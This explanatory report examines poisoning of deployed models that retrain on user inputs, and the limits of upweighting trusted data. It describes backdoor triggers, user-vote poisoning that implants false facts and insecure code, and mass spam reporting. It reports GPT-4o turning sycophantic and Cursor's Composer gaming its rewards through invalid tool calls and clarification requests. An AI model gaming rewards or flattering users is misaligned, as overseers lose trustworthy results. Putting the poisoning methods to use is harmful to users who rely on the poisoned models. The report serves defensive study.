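# Retraining a deployed model on untrusted live inputs: does giving more weight to trusted data stop poisoning?

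## What does it mean to retrain a deployed model on live inputs, and how could an attacker use it?

Retraining a deployed model means updating a machine-learning system after its release, using data that has arrived since. Operators of spam filters and coding assistants do this routinely. Most of the new data are live inputs, which the system receives from its users, such as messages, clicks, ratings and corrections. A hostile user can choose inputs to change what the model learns, which is called poisoning. A common safeguard is to train on a mixture of live inputs and a trusted set, meaning examples whose origin and labels the operator has vetted, and to give the trusted set more influence than it would have from its size alone.

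*Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses the term "continual learning" whenever data from operation affects a model's behaviour. It says the practice has security benefits, since it keeps a model current and the changes make the model harder to attack. It also warns that retraining lets "possibly untrusted sources" change how the model behaves.

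### Why operators retrain

A fixed model gets worse as the data it classifies changes, a process engineers call concept drift. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, measured it on the web addresses of phishing sites. Their random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, detected 86.3% of phishing addresses when trained and tested on 2016 data. The same model detected only 56.2% of the addresses from 2019, 65.9% of those from 2021 and 56.9% of those from 2024. A forest trained and tested on 2019 data detected 83.1%, so the 2019 addresses were only slightly harder to detect for a model trained on addresses from that year. The datasets came from several repositories, so differences in how they were collected may explain some of the gap.

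Some of this drift is deliberate. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, describes how malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools and revise the code until nothing flags it. Experts usually respond by labeling new samples and retraining the classifier on them, which takes time and money. The people who force the operator to retrain often have a motive to tamper with the new data.

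Users also notice errors that a model misses. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to a chatbot's answer. Language models revised each answer, once with the user's comment and once without it. The comment raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Another model graded the revisions, and on these real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human checker, so the exact figures are uncertain. The comments also helped on errors that the researchers had planted, where the grading was much more reliable. The experiment involved no retraining, but it shows why operators want this feedback.

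Live data is also plentiful, and it comes from real users. The company Cursor can update its coding assistant from user interactions as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor point out that a developer can simulate a computer fairly well, but simulating the person who directs the assistant is much harder. Training on real interactions removes the error that comes from simulating that person.

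How often to retrain is less settled. According to *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), the best schedule in principle balances the cost of retraining against the cost of the mistakes an old model makes. An operator can also wait until a statistical test detects drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares this approach with retraining on every new batch and with never retraining. In practice, the choice is less systematic. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers, whose retraining intervals ranged from an hour to several months. None reported a scientific procedure for choosing the interval, and one described the choice as "finger to the wind".

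### One retraining round

A retraining round is one cycle of collecting live inputs, updating the model and deploying the result. Suppose a company runs a message filter that sorts incoming messages into spam and legitimate mail. Every week it retrains the filter on 100,000 messages, 10,000 from the trusted set and 90,000 live. Unknown to the company, 50 of the live messages, or one in 1,800, are poisoned. These figures are invented, but *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) describes weekly retraining as usual in that field.

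The company begins a retraining round by collecting messages and records of what users did with them, and it must decide how far back to go. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a production model that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware. Its operators retrain it every night on the last 30 days of records, about 750,000 job attempts, so a single bad record can stay in the training data for about four weeks.

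Each stored message then needs a label, spam or legitimate. After labelling, the company filters out messages that look malformed or suspicious. *WAPP* (2026), a paper on a web firewall that learns from live traffic what normal requests look like, gives examples of the available clues: whether existing security rules flagged a request, how many separate senders produced similar ones, and how widely they were spread over time. The remaining 90,000 live messages form the untrusted set, which the company uses for training without full vetting.

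Next the company decides how much each set should count. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. The trusted weight, α, is the share of this loss that the company gives to the trusted set, and the untrusted set gets the remaining 1 − α. The company then either trains a new filter from scratch or continues training last week's version. If it continues, the new filter inherits whatever the old one had learned, good or bad.

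A retrained model may behave quite differently from its predecessor, so the NCSC guidance advises operators to treat it as a new model and, where needed, to test it as rigorously as the original release. Operators usually test it on examples held back from training. *Look Before You Launch* uses the most recent day's records. This test shows whether the model has adapted to current conditions, but when the held-back examples are live inputs, an attacker may have supplied some of them too.

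The last step in each round is deployment. Many of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed first release a new model to a small share of users, then extend it to more in stages. Careful operators also keep old versions in case they need to go back to one. The new filter then affects the data for the next round, because users seldom look in the spam folder and so seldom correct the filter's mistakes there.

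### Where the labels come from

The easiest labels to collect come from users. When someone presses "report spam" or drags a message out of the spam folder, the company records the action as a label. An attacker with an account can do the same, and so can choose the label.

For a chatbot, the equivalent is a thumbs up or thumbs down. In the setting studied in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary user controls the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the response. The user can still reward a false statement by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then giving a thumbs up only when the false one appears. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with backdoors in AI systems, describes user-generated training data as "semi-public" because anyone can contribute to it without access to the developer's internal systems. However,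 the operator can't treat every strange rating as an attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real log in which a user gave positive feedback after getting a chatbot to break its safety rules.

Staff and contractors are harder to influence, but they label data slowly. Several companies in the interviews by Shankar and colleagues used dedicated annotators or crowd workers to label live data. One engineer said feedback on live predictions always took at least two weeks to arrive. Another's company paid freelancers to label about 20 examples a day by hand, a pace at which 90,000 messages would take more than twelve years. Even with annotators who make no mistakes, the attacker still chooses which messages arrive for labelling. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack clean-label poisoning when the attacker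 controls the examples but not their labels. Its example is malware classification, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software then labels it.

The model can also label its own training data. The company might accept the current filter's labels wherever its confidence is high and train the next filter on them. An outsider can't label messages directly in this setup, but can look for messages that the current filter gets wrong and send more of them. Research reviewed by NIST has shown that poisoning a small fraction of unlabelled data can change a model's answers on chosen inputs. Attack detectors in industrial plants have a related weakness. Operators often retrain them on sensor readings from normal operation, so an attacker who feeds in readings from a corrupted sensor during that period can make a later attack look normal.

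### What the attacker wants

Attackers who poison training data have pursued three aims. One is to make the model worse in general, which the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls indiscriminate poisoning. An attacker could do this to the message filter by sending spam full of words from everyday messages. After the next round of retraining, the filter would start to block everyday messages, and users would stop relying on it. Researchers demonstrated this attack on spam filters in 2008. Operators can usually detect it because the filter's overall accuracy drops.

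In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to change the model's answer only on particular inputs. For example, a fraudster might want the filter to pass one specific fake invoice and treat all other mail as before. Such an attack hardly changes the model's overall accuracy.

The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, phrase, pattern or context. Suppose each of the 50 poisoned messages is ordinary spam with the odd phrase "harbour ledger" added and the label "legitimate". The retrained filter may learn that the phrase marks legitimate mail. The attacker could then add the phrase to any spam to get it past the filter, even months later. NIST points out that backdoor poisoning requires some control over the inputs at the time of use as well as over the training data.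 An attacker has that control over a message filter's inputs, since anyone can send a message.

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. For the filter, it is the share of spam containing "harbour ledger" that reaches the inbox. This rate can be close to 100% while accuracy on normal mail stays high, so a company that checks only accuracy could deploy the backdoored filter without noticing.

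Poisoning can also affect systems other than classifiers. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a travel-booking program that learns from ratings which flight providers its users like. Hostile ratings gradually shift the program towards results the attacker prefers, without needing a trigger.

### What the attacker controls

In the threat model that matters here, the attacker can place some examples among the live inputs and may also control their labels or ratings, but cannot change the trusted set, the training code or the stored model. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, list attacks on every stage of a machine-learning pipeline, including theft of the finished model. Weighting the training data does nothing to prevent theft or other attacks outside this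 threat model.

Within these limits, the simulated attackers in *WAPP* vary in how much they send, how many places they send from, how fast they send, how much they know about the system, and whether they adapt to what they observe. Volume and origin matter because operators can often group examples by source (the user, account, device or supplier they came from). Fifty messages sent in an hour from one new account would stand out, but they might go unnoticed if they came from 50 old accounts over a week. An attacker who knows nothing about α or the contents of the trusted set can still learn something by sending messages and seeing which ones get through.

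Much depends on the assumption that an attacker can't reach the trusted set. Somebody has to choose and label those 10,000 messages and replace them as spam changes, or the trusted set will suffer from the same drift that made retraining necessary. Some systems start without a trusted set. The firewall in *WAPP*, for example, has to learn from its first traffic, which may already contain attacks.

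### More weight for trusted data, and the return of poison

Giving the trusted set more weight is meant to limit how much any live message can influence the model. If all 100,000 messages counted equally, the trusted set would supply a tenth of the loss and α would be 0.1. Raising α to 0.5 makes each trusted message count as much as nine live ones. The model should then follow the trusted messages where they conflict with live ones. A more elaborate version, learned reweighting, weights each example by how much training on it improves the model's performance on the trusted set.

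Giving trusted data more weight may not stop the poisoning, for two reasons. First, if "harbour ledger" never occurs in the trusted set, no trusted message directly contradicts what the model learns about the phrase from the poisoned messages, so the extra weight may have little effect. Second, large networks can often fit every training example, including the poisoned ones, which researchers call interpolation. Once a network does this, it no longer has to fit some examples less well to fit others better, so there is no trade-off for the extra weight to influence.

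A separate problem is re-importing poison, which means that a later retraining round brings poisoned data or its effects back into a model that was clean or that the operator had cleaned. Suppose the company discovers the backdoor after three weeks and goes back to an older, clean filter. This doesn't change the stored messages, so if the 50 poisoned ones are still there, the next weekly round will train on them again. If the company finds and deletes them, the attacker can send 50 more. And if the backdoored filter labelled any live messages during those three weeks, its wrong labels may already be in the training data and look normal.

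## What has happened when deployed systems learned from their users?

Hostile users have tried to mislead deployed systems, but the best-known public accounts don't show that any of them poisoned a model through retraining. The failures that operators have explained most fully involved no attacker. Users gave ordinary feedback, and the operators' method of turning it into training data changed the model's behavior in ways nobody wanted. Evidence that a hostile user could do something similar on purpose comes mainly from laboratory experiments.

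### Attacks on live systems

A frequently cited case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took offline within 16 hours. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or sexist. Microsoft's own statements suggested that Tay had learned this from its users. Microsoft launched Tay with the pitch "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and said the next day, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016, *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*). *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) still used Tay as an example of deliberately poisoned training data.

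It is unclear whether Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned anything from its users. In an apology reprinted in Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". He said the attackers had exploited a vulnerability but didn't explain how. According to PCWorld, many people believed that when a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it repeated the next phrase and added it to its vocabulary. Only adding the phrase to its vocabulary would count as poisoning.

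The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer argued in *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016) that Tay had only repeated what people dictated. He wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that dictation explained almost every objectionable one. A user sent the command "repeat after me", Tay agreed, the user sent something offensive, and Tay posted it back. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reached a similar conclusion on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), and blamed poor software testing. He traced the command to ALICE, an open-source library of rules for chatbots. Both men were outside Microsoft and had to infer how Tay worked from its posts.

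Some of Tay's replies don't fit their explanation. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up". When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied with a sentence about Hitler. These replies could have come from the public data Microsoft used to build Tay, or from earlier messages in the same conversation, so they don't show that Tay learned from users after its release. Stronger evidence would be a phrase that one group of users supplied and that Tay later used, unprompted, with somebody else.

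If Tay mostly repeated what users told it to say, giving more weight to trusted data would have made little difference, because Tay could produce the offensive text without being trained on it. Other measures might have helped. Ingram quoted the technology analyst Azeem Azhar, who suggested blocking a list of terms or having people moderate Tay for its first few days.

Spammers have tried to corrupt the data that Gmail's spam filter learns from. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to let similar mail through. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Unlike researchers' earlier laboratory attacks on the SpamBayes filter, these targeted a live service.

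Bursztein's description shows that the attempts took place and were large, but he doesn't say how many accounts took part or whether the filter's decisions changed. Even an attacker who shifted one classifier might not have got much spam through, because Gmail combined several classifiers with a system that tracked senders' reputations.

He recommends three defences. The first is to stop any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data, for example by capping how many examples each user can contribute. The second is to compare each new classifier with the previous one, perhaps by running both on the same traffic before the new one takes effect. The third is to build a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content, which a new classifier must label accurately before launch.

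A golden dataset is a trusted set that the operator uses to test the model instead of training it. Testing should catch the kind of attack that the spammers attempted, because a filter that has learned to accept ordinary spam will also accept the spam in the test set. It is much less likely to catch a backdoor such as "harbour ledger", because the test messages probably wouldn't contain the trigger.

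Attackers can also do harm with feedback that no model trains on, because ratings change an app's score directly. Bursztein reports that in 2017 users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to try to lower its position in the app stores. He therefore advises operators to check that feedback is authentic and to combine it with other evidence before penalising anyone.

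### How ordinary votes misled GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the update made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had decided that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

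OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that it trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users.

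OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen without anyone deciding to lower the primary signal's weight. For example, if a company uses three equally weighted signals and adds a fourth with the same weight, each original signal's share of the total falls from a third to a quarter. OpenAI didn't publish its weights, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

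The votes were only part of the explanation, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part" once they were combined. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. It didn't report repeating the training without the votes, which would have helped to separate their effect from that of the other changes.

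OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the model's sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their responses with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes are one measure OpenAI uses in such tests, so a preference for flattery could influence both the training and the test. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

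No attacker was involved, so defences against attackers would have had little to detect. A cap on each user's votes, which Bursztein recommends against spammers, does not correct a bias that many users share. The conversations that receive votes may also be unrepresentative of overall use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that in one large collection of chatbot conversations, both positive and negative feedback tended to follow less specific prompts. Training on feedback therefore gives extra influence to the situations in which people tend to leave it.

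### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, the company whose coding assistant came up earlier, routinely trains its Composer model on user interactions, a process Jackson and colleagues call real-time reinforcement learning. Software on the user's computer records how people respond to the model's work, and Cursor converts billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions into reward signals. It then adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

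Speed matters partly because feedback is most useful when it concerns the version of the model being trained. If Cursor waited longer, it would be training the current model on reactions to an older one, and it might reinforce a behaviour past the point where more of it helps. Even fresh data is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions.

Jackson and colleagues report that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. They don't give the number of users or a margin of error. The measures have an advantage over votes, since a developer who keeps code has shown some confidence in it. But insecure code can stay in a project for a long time before anyone notices the problem.

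These gains came on top of much larger ones from other training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model trained mainly on a large body of code and then on simulated programming tasks. The model scored 61.3% on CursorBench, the company's internal test, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5. These scores aren't directly comparable with the A/B results, but they suggest that a model's abilities come mostly from other training and that live feedback refines them.

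CursorBench is also one of the tests that a new version from the five-hour cycle must pass. Its tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers, so an outside user can't easily alter them. This gives some protection against a general decline caused by bad feedback, but like Bursztein's golden dataset, the test would probably miss a backdoor. A five-hour cycle also leaves little time for the kind of hands-on testing that produced the only warning about GPT-4o.

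### Why a weight of zero is not neutral

Cursor found that discarding training examples can also affect what a model learns. Its model Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, in effect giving them zero weight. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for those calls.

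Suppose, as a simplification, that success earns a reward of +1, failure earns −1, and the model has a probability *p* of completing a task. The expected reward for trying is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is −0.6 on a task with a 20% chance of success. A broken tool call contributes nothing to training, so its reward is effectively zero, which makes it the better choice on any task with less than an even chance of success.

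Broken calls could spread even though nothing rewarded them directly. When a valid attempt fails, the model becomes less likely to make valid attempts at similar tasks. Broken calls carry no such penalty, so they can take up a growing share of the model's responses to difficult tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by including the broken calls as negative examples.

Even then, one reward for a whole session may be too imprecise to correct individual mistakes. While working on Composer 2.5, Cursor observed that a single error among hundreds of tool calls has little effect on the final reward. It therefore inserted a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and used the hint to work out which calls should have been more or less likely. It then trained the model towards those probabilities for that turn only.

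The rewards for editing had a similar gap. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking the user to clarify the request, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This would have caused a steep fall in the number of edits, but Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

For an operator who weights data, the danger is a rule that depends on something the model or the user can control. The company with the message filter discards malformed messages before training. A spammer could exploit this by making each message slightly malformed but still readable. Even if users reported thousands of these messages, the filter would never train on the reports. Rules that choose among live messages can create this gap, but giving trusted data a fixed weight doesn't, because every live message keeps some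 influence.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such gaming is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will object to a model that cheats. The argument is reasonable when most feedback is honest, but it doesn't apply to hostile users, who attack the model through the feedback they give.

### What one user could do with prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis*, the laboratory study by Hillel and colleagues, tested how much an ordinary user could change a language model through its feedback buttons. The attacker chose only the prompt and the vote, whereas most previous experiments with poisoned preference data also let the attacker control the response.

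A useful attack prompt should resemble the question that other users will ask, so that what the model learns affects its answers to them. It must also make the false answer likely enough to appear but not certain, because a thumbs up would change the model little if it would always have given that answer. To meet these conditions, the researchers used the random choice described earlier, framed as a coin flip. On heads the model should say that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle, and on tails that a wag is not a recognised species. A second version added the question "What is a wag?" to the end of the prompt.

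The coin flip worked on every model tested. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the false answer about 47% of the time, and the much larger GPT-5 did so 43% of the time. Zephyr-7B, another small open model, included the false answer in 68% of its responses. At Qwen's rate, an attacker who voted only on false answers would need about 430 prompts to collect 200 votes.

The researchers trained the two small models on sets of rated responses assembled to imitate what a service might collect. They did not attack a live service. The results below come from Zephyr-7B. The standard set contained 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned and 1,800 came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The researchers trained the model with KTO, which learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and then asked it questions without the coin-flip instruction.

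| What the attacker tried to implant | Choosing between a true or safe answer and a poisoned one | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal | The poisoned choice rose from 5% to 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | The poisoned choice rose from 34% to 80.7% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | The poisoned choice rose to 53% | 60% of solutions were insecure |

The 65% figure for the fictional animal comes from the version with the question at the end, while the plain coin-flip version reached 51%. When the researchers put false statements directly into the training data, as an attacker with inside access could, the model chose them in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave them in 93% of open-ended answers. Restricting the attacker to prompts and votes therefore weakened the attack but did not prevent it. Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning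 hardly changed.

How much the poisoning would affect other users depends on what they ask. Users of a deployed model normally share the same weights, so a change caused by one user can reach all of them. But for the fictional animal and the financial news, 200 poisoned examples mainly affected which of two answers the model picked. When the researchers asked an open question, the model answered as it would have before training. This held for training sets of up to 5,000 examples with up to 40% poisoned. But in a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of open-ended answers.

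Insecure code spread much more easily. The attacker rewarded Python code that turned off a security check when connecting to a website, so that someone could intercept the data. The target request was to fetch data from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. After training on the standard 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact that contradicts what it knows. If so, coding assistants are a more worrying target than chatbots that answer questions about animals.

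The financial-news experiment also varied the amount of ordinary feedback. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers suggest that the poisoned votes all pull the model towards the same answer, while ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and does little to pull it back. This is the same difficulty as with "harbour ledger". The experiment added ordinary examples without giving any of them extra weight, so it doesn't directly test whether giving trusted data more weight stops poisoning.

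The effect was weaker with DPO, a training method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The researchers report an 11% rate on the multiple-choice questions, measured relative to the model before training, and 5% in open-ended answers. These rates are much lower than the 51% and 65% obtained with KTO, though the researchers call them comparable to the main result. The attack may therefore depend more on the training method than their conclusion implies.

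There are other reasons not to apply the figures directly to commercial services. The experiments used small models and a few subjects, and companies may have safeguards the researchers couldn't test. Two hundred votes on coin-flip prompts from one account should also be fairly easy to spot. Searching for one suspicious phrase wouldn't be enough, though, because the attack worked at least as well when it used several wordings. The researchers contacted major model providers about the weakness before publishing.

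### Replications and confirmed attacks since 2025

No independent replication of *LLM Hypnosis* is public as of December 2026. No widely reported case from 2025 or 2026 shows hostile votes or corrections changing a deployed language model through retraining. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because operators seldom publish their feedback records. The Gmail attempts became public because Google chose to describe them.

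The closest later experiment, *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026), studied an AI agent that learns by revising a written description of its skills instead of its weights. A component called the Analyst compares the agent's work with reference answers and writes new rules. The researchers poisoned the reference answers in four ways. The Analyst wrote a rule about the trigger each time, but only one version, which linked the tag "ZEPHYR-17" to the closely related phrase "ZEPHYR VERIFIED", kept the attacker's exact wording in the saved skill. The Analyst's summaries dropped the wording in two others, and the fourth version failed a test on clean data. The researchers ran each version only once, so the comparison can't show how often each would succeed.

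The same experiments distinguished between the data used to write a rule and the data used to test it. Poisoned test answers never reached the Analyst, so they couldn't create a rule, but they could raise a bad rule's score and help it get adopted. In a more structured task that involved tools, the poisoned rules did not persist. An operator in this position would need to protect the test data as carefully as the training data.

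Some reports of poisoning concern material on the web, not feedback from users. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* relays a 2026 case in which a technology journalist published a made-up ranking of reporters who were good at eating hot dogs, and leading chatbots repeated it in less than 24 hours. Despite the post's title, that speed suggests that the chatbots found the page through a web search while answering, rather than being retrained on it. If so, giving more weight to trusted training data would have had no effect, since the false claim was in the model's input and did not change its parameters.

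## How much does a fixed weight on trusted data limit the damage?

A fixed weight on trusted data limits how much live data can raise a model's average loss on the trusted set, but it does almost nothing to limit a backdoor whose trigger isn't in that set. Weighting is also less dependable in large networks, because after long training they can end up nearly the same whatever weight the operator chose.

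### The weighted loss

Let L_T be a model's average loss on the trusted set and L_U its average loss on the untrusted set. Training with a trusted weight of α means looking for the model with the lowest value of

αL_T + (1 − α)L_U.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) analysed this formula for problems without an attacker. One of its examples is a spam filter trained on many people's mail that must work for a new user who has marked only a few messages. The new user's messages correspond to the trusted set, and the large collection corresponds to the live data.

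Since L_T and L_U are averages, the influence of one message depends on the size of its set as well as on α. In the running example, each of the 10,000 trusted messages gets α/10,000 of the total weight, and each of the 90,000 live messages gets (1 − α)/90,000. One trusted message therefore counts for 9α/(1 − α) live messages, which is 1 at α = 0.1, 9 at α = 0.5 and 81 at α = 0.9.

The company can apply the weight by multiplying losses or by drawing trusted messages more often. Ben-David and colleagues multiplied losses in their experiments. At α = 0.9, this means multiplying the loss on each trusted message by 9 and dividing the loss on each live message by 9. The alternative leaves the losses unchanged and draws trusted messages often enough that they make up 90% of the messages the filter trains on. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that the two methods are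 equivalent if every training step uses the whole dataset. In practice, each step uses a small random batch, and drawing examples more often then gives steadier steps and faster learning than multiplying losses, but a higher risk of overfitting.

The choice also affects how often the filter trains on the poisoned messages. If the company draws 100,000 messages at α = 0.9, each trusted message is drawn nine times on average, while the 50 poisoned ones are drawn about five or six times in total. If it multiplies losses instead, all 50 appear in every pass through the data, each with a ninth of its normal weight.

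Even when nobody is attacking, extra weight on trusted data makes the result depend more heavily on a few messages, so chance peculiarities in them matter more. By the error bound that Ben-David and colleagues derived, 100,000 messages at α = 0.9 give about as much precision as 12,300 equally weighted ones, which is little better than using the 10,000 trusted messages alone. At α = 0.5, they give about as much as 36,000.

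### Two limits on the damage

The first limit concerns the loss on the trusted set. Suppose that L_U always lies between 0 and some ceiling B. Let θ be the model that training finds and θ_T the model with the lowest possible trusted loss. Since θ has the lowest weighted loss of all models, its total can't be higher than that of θ_T:

αL_T(θ) + (1 − α)L_U(θ) ≤ αL_T(θ_T) + (1 − α)L_U(θ_T).

Collecting the trusted terms on the left and dividing by α gives

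L_T(θ) − L_T(θ_T) ≤ [(1 − α)/α] × [L_U(θ_T) − L_U(θ)].

The last bracket is a difference between two numbers from 0 to B, so it can't exceed B. The trusted loss is therefore at most B(1 − α)/α above the best possible. This holds even if the attacker wrote all 90,000 live messages.

| Trusted weight α | Live messages that count as much as one trusted message | Largest possible rise in trusted loss | Share of total weight on the 50 poisoned messages |
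|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (unweighted) | 1 | 9B | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 9 | B | 0.028% |
| 0.9 | 81 | 0.11B | 0.0056% |
| 0.99 | 891 | 0.01B | 0.00056% |

If the trusted loss has the same ceiling B, a limit of B or 9B is useless, because the loss can't rise by more than B anyway. The guarantee is useful only when α is above 0.5. Suppose the company could directly minimize the filter's error rate, so that B is 1. At α = 0.9, the error rate on the trusted set could then be at most 11 percentage points above the lowest achievable rate.

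Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, can be arbitrarily large when the model is confidently wrong. The limit therefore applies only if the company caps the loss on each live message and training finds the true minimum of the weighted loss. If training stops above that minimum, the limit rises by the difference divided by α.

The second limit concerns how far the model's parameters can move. It uses the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a loss changes as the parameters change. Suppose that the gradient of L_U never has a length greater than G. Suppose also that L_T is μ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least μ, like a bowl with no flat part. At the minimum of the weighted loss the two gradients cancel:

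α∇L_T(θ) = −(1 − α)∇L_U(θ).

The trusted gradient at θ therefore has a length of at most (1 − α)G/α. Strong convexity makes this length at least μ times the distance between θ and θ_T, so θ is at most (1 − α)G/(αμ) from θ_T, the parameters that the trusted set alone would give. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts this bound by a factor of 81, from 9G/μ to 0.11G/μ.

Logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up a score for each feature, meets the convexity condition if the operator penalizes large parameters. Neural networks generally don't meet it, because their losses have flat directions and many separate minima.

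Both limits describe the trusted messages the company already has. For new messages of the same kind, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, proved a bound on the damage from live data. The bound grows with 1 − α and with the discrepancy between trusted and live data, which is the largest difference between any available model's loss on one and its loss on the other. The proof assumes that each source draws its examples independently from a fixed distribution, but an attacker can change tactics after seeing the results. The researchers also tested their method, which weights sources automatically, on six kinds of corrupted image data, including shuffled labels and blurred pictures, but none included a trigger.

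### Why the limits don't cover a new trigger

Weighting works best when the trusted and live data label the same kind of message differently. Suppose spammers send 200 copies of a parcel-delivery scam and mark them all "not spam", much as the groups attacking Gmail did, and the trusted set contains 20 examples of the scam labelled as spam. If the filter can't tell these messages apart, the probability of spam it gives them will match the weighted share of spam labels. That probability is 9% at α = 0.1, 47% at α = 0.5 and 89% at α = 0.9.

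The 50 messages containing "harbour ledger" are different, because the phrase never occurs in the trusted set. Take a simple filter that adds up a score for each word or phrase and treats a positive total as legitimate. The poisoned messages are ordinary spam, so suppose their other words add up to −4. The filter has to choose a score, v, for "harbour ledger". Only the poisoned messages contain the phrase, so the only part of the weighted loss that depends on v is

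(1 − α) × (50/90,000) × log(1 + e^(4 − v)).

This falls as v rises, whatever the value of α. A larger α only makes the slope gentler, and no trusted message pushes v back down. With enough training, the filter gives the phrase a score above 4 and delivers any similar spam that contains it.

Neither limit prevents this. The trusted loss L_T doesn't depend on v, so it can stay at its minimum, well within the first limit, while the backdoor forms. Because L_T is flat in the direction of v, μ is zero and the second limit allows any distance.

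The problem wouldn't show up in the average loss on honest messages either. At α = 0.9, the poisoned messages carry 0.0056% of the total weight, so by the same reasoning as for the first limit, they can raise the weighted loss on all the other messages by at most 0.000056B.

The result changes somewhat if the company penalizes large scores. Suppose it adds 0.000005v² to the loss and the scores of the other words stay fixed. The filter then gives spam containing the phrase an 88% probability of being legitimate at α = 0.1, about 80% at α = 0.5, and 37% at α = 0.9. If the filter delivers every message with a probability above 50%, only α = 0.9 of these three weights stops the backdoor.

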